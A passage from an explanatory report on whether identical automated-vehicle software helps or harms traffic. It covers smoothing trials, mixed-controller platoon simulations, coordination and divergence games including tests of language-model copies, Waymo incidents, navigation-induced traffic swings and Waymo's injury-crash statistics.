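| Traffic flow (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The first run gives good evidence that the special car caused the improvement. Traffic was smoothest at a set speed of 7.5 metres per second. When the researchers raised this to 8, slightly faster than the traffic could go, a wave returned. It faded when they went back to 7.5 and reappeared after they switched the controller off.

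In this experiment, one car smoothed the traffic by driving differently from the rest. The other drivers had all received the same instruction to close gaps, which tends to amplify a wave. A trained driver also smoothed the traffic, so the car did not need to be automated.

A ring is a special case, though, because a disturbance keeps returning to the same damping car, while on an open road it passes each car only once. If each of the twenty other cars amplified a disturbance by a factor of 1.1, the damping car would have to cut it to less than 15% of its size for the wave to die out. Other drivers also couldn't change lanes into the gap that the damping car left. The result comes from only three short runs, and the instruction to close gaps may have made the waves unusually strong.

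### A hundred cars in Nashville

Some of the same researchers tried the idea in real traffic in November 2022, on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. The fleet had 100 cars, 97 of them Nissan Rogues and the rest Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s. More than 150 hired drivers drove assigned routes in the morning rush hour and switched on the experimental cruise control in their assigned lanes. A set of 276 cameras along about four miles of the road recorded the movements of all vehicles, including ordinary commuters' cars.

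The cars shared a central plan but not all of the software that carried it out. A server combined reports from the test cars with commercial traffic data and sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network. A controller on each car then adjusted its speed to suit the target and the car in front. The controllers had to differ because the researchers could set the acceleration directly on the Toyotas but could only change the settings of the built-in adaptive cruise control on the Nissans and Cadillacs.

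This arrangement lets different models work together, as a common safety rule does, but it also makes them depend on the same information. The commercial traffic data were typically about three minutes old. The server was designed to correct for the delay, but if its estimate was wrong, it could have sent the wrong target speed to many cars at once.

Drivers used the experimental controllers 38% of the time on November 16 and 78% on November 17, partly because they were more comfortable with the system and partly because the data link was more reliable. Traffic waves still crossed the recorded section on both days. Lee and colleagues had not expected so few cars to remove every wave.

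*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer effect from one part of the trial, in which a single car driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced fluctuations in speed and speed differences between vehicles. This fits the ring-road result, but the trial didn't test whether 100 identical cars would have done better than the mixed fleet.

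Researchers are still using the cameras to study how much such smoothing could achieve. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday morning traffic from 2024 and more than 500,000 vehicle paths generated from the recordings. It analyses potential emission reductions, so it doesn't replace another trial with real cars.

### Three controllers in one platoon

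Ghiro, Franceschini and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous CACC Coexistence*, compared uniform and mixed lines directly. They expect competing manufacturers to write their own cooperative cruise control, so they simulated what would happen when such cars met and formed a platoon. They used three controllers from earlier research:

- **Ploeg** resembles ACC but has a time gap of 0.5 seconds instead of 1.2. Each car receives the acceleration command of the car in front by radio.
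- **PATH** keeps the same distance at every speed. Each car uses data from the car in front and from the platoon's leader.
- **GSBL** also keeps a fixed distance, but each car takes account of the car behind as well, as if springs connected them.

One table in the paper swaps the spacing rules of Ploeg and PATH, but the paper's equations and text match this description.

Ghiro and colleagues had to make two additions before the controllers would work together, one of which was a rule for choosing leaders. PATH and GSBL need a leader to follow, and it isn't obvious which car that should be in a mixed line. They assumed that each car would treat the nearest car ahead with a different controller as its leader. In a test with a Ploeg car among PATH cars, the gaps behind the Ploeg car varied less under this rule than when the PATH cars followed the front car of the platoon.

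They also had to change GSBL's emergency behaviour, because its designers had assumed that every car in the platoon would run GSBL. In the new version, a car reacts more strongly if its leader brakes harder than 2 m/s², or if it is closing on a car less than 4 metres ahead. The results for mixed platoons therefore depend partly on changes that manufacturers of real cars would have to agree on.

The researchers simulated every possible mixture of the three controllers in platoons of 4 and 8 cars, and 1,000 random mixtures in platoons of 16. In the first test, the front car's speed rose and fell between 90 and 110 km/h every ten seconds. In the second, it braked from 100 km/h to a standstill at 8 m/s².

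To measure safety, they compared the smallest gap in front of each car with the smallest gap in front of the same car in a uniform platoon, where every car used that car's controller. The table gives the largest reduction in this gap that they found, in metres.

| Cars in platoon | All three controllers, speed waves | All three controllers, braking | Ploeg and PATH only, speed waves | Ploeg and PATH only, braking |
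|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 2.28 | 2.80 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 3.65 | no mixtures listed | no mixtures listed |

No cars collided in these tests, and Ghiro and colleagues say that none came close, but their figures for road space suggest a smaller margin in the worst 16-car mixture. A uniform GSBL platoon takes up about a seventh of the space of a line of ACC cars, which at 100 km/h means gaps of around 5 metres. The car whose smallest gap shrank by 3.65 metres ran GSBL, so it probably came within about a metre and a half of the car in front. Worse mixtures may exist, because the tests covered only 1,000 of the roughly 14 million possible with 16 cars.

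Mixing only the Ploeg and PATH controllers did little harm. In the worst 8-car case, the smallest gap was 0.75 metres shorter than in a uniform platoon. The 16-car results for these two controllers cover only uniform platoons, so there is no evidence on mixing them beyond eight cars. Ploeg and PATH use data only from cars ahead, so a car behind can't disturb the ones in front of it. GSBL does respond to the car behind, so a Ploeg car there, which keeps a longer gap, makes the GSBL car drop back.

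Mixed platoons were also less comfortable. In the speed-wave test, the highest acceleration in the worst 16-car mixture was 1.67 m/s² above that of the same car in a line of ACC cars. In a uniform PATH platoon, the difference was 0.93 m/s², so a good part of the discomfort seems to come from driving close together. The comparison also favours ACC, because Ghiro and colleagues gave it a time gap that made it string stable, which the commercial systems tested by Gunter and colleagues were not.

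### Mixed platoons in dense traffic

Ghiro and colleagues then placed platoons in heavier traffic, on a simulated three-lane ring road 10 kilometres long. They varied the density from 10 to 180 vehicles per kilometre and put 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles in platoons. The remaining cars used ordinary ACC. For comparison, they simulated roads with only ACC cars or only human drivers. They ran each of the 380 combinations ten times.

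Platoons increased the number of vehicles per hour at every density, especially when they were longer or made up a larger share of traffic. Randomly mixed platoons carried more traffic than uniform Ploeg platoons because their PATH and GSBL cars left shorter gaps.

The researchers also measured how much each vehicle's speed varied during a run. Speeds varied most with simulated human drivers, whose traffic developed stop-and-go waves. They varied slightly more with mixed platoons than with uniform ones, but most of the variation in mixed traffic came from faster cars slowing down before they overtook slower ones.

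Some high-density runs ended in accidents, and all of these runs included GSBL cars. Accidents occurred with uniform GSBL platoons as well as mixed ones, so using the same controller throughout a platoon did not prevent them. Ghiro and colleagues attribute some to the way GSBL or ACC controlled distance and others to aggressive lane changes by cars outside the platoons. They excluded the accident runs from the traffic-flow results, so the figures for the densest traffic cover only runs without accidents.

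All of these results come from simulation. The radio link was reliable and updated at least ten times a second, and every car's engine and brakes responded with the same delay. On the ring road, the platoons had already formed at the start and never changed lanes. Real mixtures would also combine different brakes, loads and tyres, and would sometimes lose messages, so the advantage of uniform platoons could be larger or smaller than in the simulation.

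The platoons also never shared the road with human drivers. *Longitudinal Safety Analysis For Heterogeneous Platoon Of Automated And Human Vehicles* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) simulated a line of 11 cars, some automated and some with human drivers, in which the front car braked as hard as it could. Under one rule, automated cars braked just hard enough to match the speed of the car ahead before the gap became too short. As their share rose from none to all, the crash rate fell from 0.44 to 0.02. Under another rule, they braked at full force immediately. Crashes increased when automated cars made up 10% of the line, probably because the people behind them couldn't react as quickly, then fell as the share rose further. A controller that works well in a uniform line can therefore be dangerous while only a few cars have it.

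Mixed platoons also depend on the data the cars exchange. In Ghiro and colleagues' method, a car needs data on which controller each car ahead is using before it can select a leader. The standard messages that connected cars broadcast today do not include this. The first recommendation for CACC from the engineering body SAE, published in October 2023, uses a time gap, as ACC does. If a later standard added the controller type to the messages, manufacturers could keep their own controllers, but they would still need to test how those controllers behave together.

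## What happens when identical agents need to do different things?

Cars in a platoon mostly have to do the same thing at the same time, but when two cars meet head-on at a gap between parked vehicles, one must go while the other waits. If both go, they block the gap, and if both wait, neither gets through. Identical software helps when every car has to keep to the same side of the road, but it can be a handicap at the gap because both cars may make the same choice.

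### Two games

Choosing a side of the road is a coordination game, in which agents do well only if they choose the same action. Choosing who goes first is a divergence game, which requires them to choose different actions. In both games, each car receives 1 if the cars get past each other and 0 if they don't.

| Coordination game | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Car A keeps left | 1 | 0 |
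| Car A keeps right | 0 | 1 |

| Divergence game | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | 0 | 1 |
| Car A waits | 1 | 0 |

The agreement rate of two agents is the probability that they choose the same action, which served earlier as a measure of uniformity. If they choose action k with probabilities pₖ and qₖ, the agreement rate is Σ pₖqₖ. The average payoff equals the agreement rate in the coordination game and one minus the agreement rate in the divergence game, so any increase in agreement raises the payoff in the first game by exactly as much as it lowers it in the second. For example, if each car in the divergence game goes with probability 0.8, they match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so they get through the gap only 32% of the time.

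*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which two users run the same program, with no randomness, on the same input. Both copies give the same answer, so the agreement rate is 1, and they always succeed in the coordination game and always fail in the divergence game.

Trying again doesn't help, because both copies observe the same failure, respond to it in the same way and fail again. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two identical robots that start midway between two charging bays. Whatever strategy they share, both go left or both go right, so they never take separate bays. The same thing happens in larger groups. Agents in a ring might all start out red and each need a different colour from their neighbours. If they all follow one fixed rule, they all turn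 blue together and then all red again. *LoopBench* (2025), a test of language-model agents on such rings, leaves simple fixed rules out of its comparison because they provably fail there.

The need to act differently limits the argument that identical cars are safer because they can predict each other. Suppose car A predicts that car B will wait, so car A goes. Car B runs the same program, so it makes the same prediction about car A and goes too. The cars can predict each other perfectly only if the program settles on one action, and then both cars take that action.

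Real cars rarely have exactly the same input, and a small difference can determine which one goes first. If the rule gives priority to the car nearer the gap, a lead of ten centimetres is enough, provided both cars identify the same one as nearer. But if each car's distance measurements can be off by twenty centimetres, each may calculate that it is nearer, in which case both will go.

### Breaking the tie by chance

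A random draw can make identical agents act differently. If two cars each toss a coin to decide whether to go or wait, they choose differently half the time, and one goes first. Otherwise, they toss again. They need two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still stuck after five is about 3%. On a real road, the coin should decide how long each car waits before it creeps forward, so that a failed round wastes little time.

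Computer networks have long used this method. As Educated Guesswork's *Self-Driving Vehicles, Monoculture, and You* explains, the computers on an early Ethernet network shared a single wire. If two transmitted at once, their messages collided. Each computer then waited a random time before trying again, and the waits grew longer after further collisions. A computer could save time by retransmitting immediately if no others did, but if they all did, their messages would collide again.

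Choosing at random works better when there are more options. An agent that picks one of n options at random avoids the other agent's choice with probability 1 − 1/n, whatever the other does, and no other method can guarantee more. That is 50% with two options and 90% with ten. In a coordination game, where the agents need to make the same choice, random choice succeeds only 1/n of the time, so an agent first has to recognise which game it is in. The agents' draws must also be independent. Two copies of a program will draw the same results if they start from the same seed, the number that fixes a computer's "random" sequence.

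### Breaking the tie by priority

A priority rule such as "the lower number goes first" removes the need for repeated attempts. Both agents can run the same program and still act differently, because the rule depends on something that differs between them, such as an identity number. TCAS similarly uses transponder addresses when two aircraft pick the same direction.

At many four-way stops, the first car to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the right has priority. This rule fails if four cars arrive at once, because each has another on its right. Cars must also share a priority rule before they can use it to decide which goes and which waits. If one company's cars give way to traffic from the right and another's to traffic from the left, two cars may both wait or both go.

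*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two otherwise identical agents must differ to divide a task between them. Two copies of Qwen3.5, a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, had to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls, within ten steps. At each step both chose a target at the same time, without communicating, and if they chose the same one, neither got it. The researchers prompted each copy to work out from the scene how to divide the work.

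The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and the labels used to tell the copies apart. The table gives the share of runs in which the copies collected everything in time.

| Labels for the two copies | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader and follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

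In another version, both copies had to choose the same target at each step. They succeeded in every run, with or without labels, which is very close to what the theory predicts for identical programs.

Raising the temperature helped surprisingly little. Two agents picking at random from the remaining targets would pick different ones with probability 7/8 at the first step, then 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 as the targets ran out. They would avoid collisions entirely in only 27% of runs, but with ten steps available they would finish in time in about 98%. The unlabelled copies finished in time in 11% to 13% of runs, so even at a high temperature they must still have tended to pick the same targets.

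A label works only if the agent uses it in its reasoning. With a simpler prompt that asked for the most useful next action, copies labelled leader and follower succeeded in only 41% of runs. When Yuan and colleagues then showed one copy the list of targets in reverse order, success rose to 95%, presumably because each copy started from the top of its own list. But when the copies had to choose the same target, reversing one copy's list cut success from 97% to zero.

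### People and language models in the same games

Ballestero and colleagues compared people with language models in both kinds of game. In November 2025 they recruited 301 people in the United States through an online platform and collected answers from 16 models. The 12 open-ended questions included "name any city in the world" and requests for a colour, a letter, a month and a positive number.

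Each person took part in one of three versions. In the first, any valid answer would do. In the second, people could earn a bonus only if their answer matched another randomly chosen participant's, and in the third only if it differed. The bonus was one dollar, on top of a one-dollar fee. The researchers asked every model each question 50 times in each version, which gave 28,800 answers. The models had no memory of earlier questions and received no money, but the prompt promised a "reward" for matching or differing. The table gives the average agreement rates.

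| Pair | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models' answers started out far more alike than people's. The models did respond to incentives, and two copies of a model matched more than twice as often as two people when matching was rewarded. When differing was rewarded, the copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, nearly seven times as often as people did.

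The individual answers help explain both results. With no incentive, about 6% of the models' answers to the number question were 1, but this rose to 79% when the models had to match. When they had to differ, a fifth of their answers to the shape question were "pentagon", and an unusual answer doesn't help if other copies choose it too.

Models varied widely around this average. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time when they should have differed, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time. No model did as well as people. Most of the models that wrote out their reasoning discussed sensible strategies, such as looking for obscure answers, so they generally seem to have understood the task.

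The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Asking one model 50 times is a little like asking one person 50 times and wiping their memory after each answer, whereas the human figures come from many different people. Pairs of different models may be a better comparison, and they agreed 8% of the time when differing was rewarded, only four percentage points more than people. The prompts with a reward also included an instruction to think thoroughly, which the others lacked. When Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction to the prompt with no incentive, agreement between copies of the 14 models that remained available fell from 57% to 45%, still about three times the human figure.

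### Attempts to make the copies differ

Ballestero and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce agreement between copies. They told the models to play people with the ages, genders, occupations, education and ethnicities of 50 of the human participants. Copies with these personas behaved more like people but were still worse at differing. Between different models, the personas did not improve differing and made matching harder.

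The researchers also repeated the experiment with ten models at their highest and lowest allowed temperatures. High temperatures made copies agree less in all three versions, so they did better at differing and worse at matching. Low temperatures had the opposite effect. Even at the highest temperature, the models were still worse than people at differing and better at matching.

Models did much better at giving different answers when they were told to randomise than when they had to find their own way to differ. The researchers asked 14 models to list 100 valid answers, or all of them for letters and months, and then choose one at random. Two copies of the same model chose the same answer 12% of the time, and two different models did so 3% of the time. Perfectly random choices from identical lists would match about 2% of the time on average, so the models still chose some answers too often,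 but they could clearly produce enough answers.

Two copies agreed least often when they were given different methods. When one chose at random from its list and the other tried to differ, they agreed 4% of the time, the same rate as people. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy of themselves reduced agreement by only two percentage points, although more of them then reasoned about randomising.

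### Tests of newer models

All 16 models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in single-round games against copies of themselves. The games offered two to ten actions, and the models could not communicate. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best. Zero was the benchmark for players who choose independently, based on a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone.

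Several of the 11 smaller models with downloadable weights scored below −0.5 in the divergence game, although they did well when they had to match. Size made no consistent difference. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the divergence game, and both newer commercial models beat the benchmark in nearly all the games.

The high-scoring copies probably had something to tell them apart, so their scores don't show that identical agents can differ without help. Two copies that choose independently with the same probabilities can't do better than uniform random choice in a pure divergence game. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and those labels would be enough for a priority rule. The newer models seem to be better at finding and using such a difference.

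*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from small cooperative games. In one, two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and must swap places, but the middle section has room for only one of them. Copies of GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of runs and took about nine turns on average. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast never failed and took about six.

In another game, both agents start on the same side of a bridge that collapses if they are on it together for too long. Copies of GPT-5.2 failed in 10% of runs and copies of Grok in 14%. One possible reason is that a rule like "the one on the left goes first" can settle the tunnel game but not the bridge game. The researchers then added an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions and divisions of roles. This helped in several other games, but on the bridge it raised Grok's failures to 30% because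 the copies waited for each other to go first.

Hayler and colleagues also found that different models can fail at tasks that require a shared convention. In a third game, one player sees a cat or a dog and can tell the other which it is only by switching a lamp on or leaving it off. Gemini 3 Pro switched the lamp on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took a lit lamp to mean a dog. Each gave reasons why its own choice was natural. Copies of Gemini interpreted each other's signals correctly, but copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 53% of runs, so running the same model doesn't guarantee the same convention.

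The first player could also pay to show the other the animal, which is the safe choice when the two have no agreed signal. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol did this far less often than GPT-5.2, whereas Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did it more often when they reasoned for longer. Progress therefore seems to depend on the model and the game. All of these studies tested language models in text games, so they provide little direct evidence of how driving software behaves.

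### Waymo cars that honked at each other

In August 2024, people living next to a parking lot in San Francisco's South of Market district complained that driverless Waymo cars were honking at each other at night. One resident told the Los Angeles Times that the honking had gone on for two weeks and often woke him (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*).

According to heise's *Honking in parking lots at night*, the honking came from a safety feature that sounded a car's horn when another vehicle reversed towards it, to prevent low-speed collisions. With many Waymos manoeuvring close together in the lot, this set off chain reactions. A company spokesperson said the feature had worked well in the city, but Waymo had not expected it to go off so often in its own lots. Waymo responded with a software update.

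The honking rule made sense for a single car among human drivers, who might hear the horn and stop. Filling a lot with cars that followed the same rule multiplied the noise, but this doesn't prove that identical software was the underlying cause. A single Waymo among reversing delivery vans would also have honked repeatedly, and cars from several companies could have had a similar feature. The cars could still park despite the honking, so this was a failure to foresee a situation rather than a deadlock.

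### Three Waymos on a dead-end street

On December 6, 2025, three driverless Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two had made what Waymo called "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reported that the third, coming from the other direction, appeared to have stopped when it detected them. The cars had no passengers. Residents couldn't drive out until a Waymo employee arrived.

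Waymo said that it was looking into the incident, but did not give a cause in its statement. The incident may have been a divergence game that identical cars were bound to lose, with each car expecting the other to stay put while it turned. But one car may also have misjudged the distance or failed to see part of the other, and two human drivers turning in the same narrow street could have touched as well. The two vehicles in the third car's way are enough to explain why it stopped. To show that identical software was to blame, an investigator would have to replay the encounter with one of the cars running a different program.

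A video from July 2024 fits the theory more closely. Hayler and colleagues, who based their tunnel game on the video, describe two Waymos hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. They think such caution works well with human drivers, who tend to take the initiative, but leads to deadlock when both cars are equally cautious. However, this is their interpretation of a short video, and two polite human drivers sometimes get stuck in the same way.

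### When every car takes the same road

Identical choices can also cause trouble among cars that never meet at a gap. Educated Guesswork discusses a San Francisco woman whose driveway dozens of Waymo cars used to turn round every day for weeks, sometimes queuing to do so. Waymo denied that its technology had failed and said the cars were obeying the same road rules as everyone else. The nuisance came from so many cars making the same choice, since one car turning in a driveway hardly matters. The queues suggest that the driveway wasn't always the fastest option for the cars either.

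Choosing a route is a divergence game with many players. Suppose two roads lead to the same place, and each takes 10 + n/50 minutes when n cars use it. If a thousand cars split evenly, every trip takes 20 minutes. If they all take the same road, every trip takes 30 minutes, although a single car on the other road would take just over 10.

Shared advice can produce this result even when it is based on accurate measurements. Suppose the split starts slightly uneven and an app recommends whichever road was faster for the last group of a thousand cars. All the cars in the next group then take that road.

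| Group | Cars on road A | Cars on road B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 480 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 30 |

A difference of less than a minute in the first group makes the average trip ten minutes longer from then on. Each report is correct when the app measures it but wrong by the time the cars have acted on it. Because the cars all react the same way, traffic swings from one road to the other instead of settling at an even split.

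The harm depends on how many drivers follow the advice. If a share f of them follow it and the rest split evenly, the average trip takes 20 + 10f² minutes. That is 20.4 minutes if a fifth follow it, 22.5 if half do, and 30 if all do. The average rises slowly at first and then faster, so a recommendation that does little harm when few drivers use it can cause serious delays once most do.

The remedies are the same as at the narrow gap. If every car tosses a coin, the number on each road will usually be within about 30 of an even split, and the average trip will take almost exactly 20 minutes. A priority rule, such as odd number plates on road A and even ones on road B, would do slightly better if odd and even plates were equally common. Both methods rely on the two roads being equally good. If an accident blocks road A, the cars need information about it, but they shouldn't all react at once.

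Moving only some of the traffic is a compromise. If 10% of the drivers on the slower road switch each time, the number of cars on each road in this example ends up swinging between about 526 and 474, and trip times stay within half a minute of 20 minutes. Engineers saw this kind of swing long before navigation apps were common. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes a traffic simulation in which a program that always chose the faster route sent cars back and forth between routes. When the swings became obvious, the modellers discarded the latest set of plans and re-routed a smaller share of the trips.

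### What studies of navigation advice have found

Several models with more realistic traffic produce similar swings. In *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009), drivers choose between a bypass and a motorway where a stalled vehicle blocks a lane. If they choose by the latest travel times, traffic always ends up swinging back and forth between the two routes. A travel time is known only when a car finishes its trip, so the number of cars on the motorway rises well before the reported time does.

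*Prediction feedback in intelligent traffic systems* (2009) describes a two-road model that Wahle and colleagues had studied earlier. The model divides drivers into those who follow an information board and those who choose at random, so researchers can vary how many rely on the same signal. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) finds that reporting travel times averaged over a longer period, or having fewer drivers follow the advice, can prevent congestion caused by delayed information. Both changes make the traffic as a whole react less strongly to each report.

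Shared route advice can do harm even when traffic doesn't swing back and forth between routes. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, modelled roads with limited capacity, on which some drivers follow an app and others stick to fixed preferences. They proved that traffic in their model always settles into a steady state, but in some cases only part of it gets through and the rest queues at the starting point. Whether this happens depends on how many drivers use the app.

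In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They based the trips on GPS records and took directions from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They raised the share of drivers who followed a service from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each setting ten times. The other drivers took the fastest route with small random deviations, to imitate people's imperfect knowledge of the roads.

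As more drivers used a service, the number of different road segments that cars used rose by about 1% at most, then began to fall at some point between 25% and 50% of drivers. In heavy traffic, cars used fewer segments when everyone followed the same service than when nobody did: 12% to 14% fewer in Florence, 10% to 14% fewer in Rome and 4% to 7% fewer in Milan.

The effect on carbon dioxide emissions varied by city. In heavy traffic in Rome, emissions were lowest when between 20% and 70% of drivers followed a navigation service, depending on the service. When everyone followed one, emissions were 9.1% higher with Bing Maps and 2.2% higher with Google Maps than with no navigation service. The services had sent cars onto a few major roads that were already busy. In Milan they sent cars onto major roads that had been quiet, and Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19% to 22% even when everyone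 followed them. Concentrating traffic is therefore harmful mainly when the chosen roads have little room left.

Using several competing services didn't change the pattern. Routes from different services overlapped by 76% on average, and simulations that mixed services gave similar results to those with only one. The companies had presumably written their own software, but they were solving the same problem with similar data. Even TomTom's fuel-saving routes followed the same trend, because each was chosen for one car without considering where the others were going.

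These simulations probably understate the value of live information, and they don't test the swings it can cause. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic rather than current conditions. They also cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the company's routing cut travel times by 6.5% and emissions by 1.7%. That result is compatible with theirs, since navigation advice often helped in their simulations too, especially in light traffic or when only some drivers followed it.

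Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services choose the best route for each driver separately, because a service can't make drivers take a slower road for the common good. A robotaxi operator can make its cars do so. It knows where they are all going and could send half of them down each road, or limit how many use the same driveway.

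## Are uniform robotaxi fleets safer than human drivers?

Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The cars have not driven enough miles to support a similar claim about deaths, and nobody has measured how much of their safety comes from all of them driving the same way. Uniformity lets an operator fix every car at once with an update, but a faulty update can also reach every car.

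### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's public "Safety Impact" data hub covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, with police records of human crashes in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

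The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
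| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All types, including rarer ones | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

If crashes happen at random at a steady rate, the 95% interval around Waymo's 183 crashes is about 157 to 212, which means a reduction of 79% to 85%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo's percentages imply 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95% with an interval of about 85% to 99%. Both intervals treat the human figures as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

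Rear-end crashes fell least and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The cars' unfamiliar driving may also contribute, since Rahmani and colleagues found that people at junctions braked harder behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones.

Waymo's researchers published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), in 2024 Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, and crashes between vehicles at junctions again showed the largest reduction. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries in that study. The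 reduction in injury crashes has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Its study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), led by Eric Teoh, analysed the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. The interval for that reduction is roughly 59% to 75%, allowing only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

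The IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. It counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox.

### Disputes over the comparison

Transport writer David Zipper's *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026) collects objections from researchers unconvinced by Waymo's record. Some concern the human benchmark, which matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, a different outcome measured over a different period. Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which produces a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The adjustment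 is reasonable because busy streets are harder to drive on, and even against the Phoenix rate, Waymo's San Francisco cars would have had about 66% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo also raises the human benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark affects the size of Waymo's advantage, but no plausible benchmark seems to eliminate it.

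Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper that comparing Waymo's cars with human driving in general was unfair because they had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways for this reason, which makes the comparison fair for city streets. It provides little evidence about freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles. The comparison also cannot be adjusted for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

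Liu also objected that Waymo controls what it publishes. Waymo's staff co-wrote the peer-reviewed papers, but anyone can download the crash list and match it to the federal reports. The IIHS study weakens this objection further, although the IIHS had to rely on mileage Waymo volunteered.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag fired were also 82% less frequent. This is a good answer, because whether an airbag fires depends on the force of the crash.

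Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, argued that companies should also disclose how much remote staff help the cars. Waymo answered that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. Researchers can't tell from that answer how often the staff prevent a crash, so they can't use the figures to judge the software alone.

Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) called the safety advantage "aspirational" when Waymo's main study covered about seven million miles. That criticism is now out of date for injury crashes on city streets, where the evidence is much stronger. Brookings also warned that there were too few miles to judge deaths, which is still true.

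### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Suppose people have 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 84 million. Zipper gives a similar US average of about one every 80 million. If a fleet had exactly this death rate λ, the probability that it would drive m miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λm)

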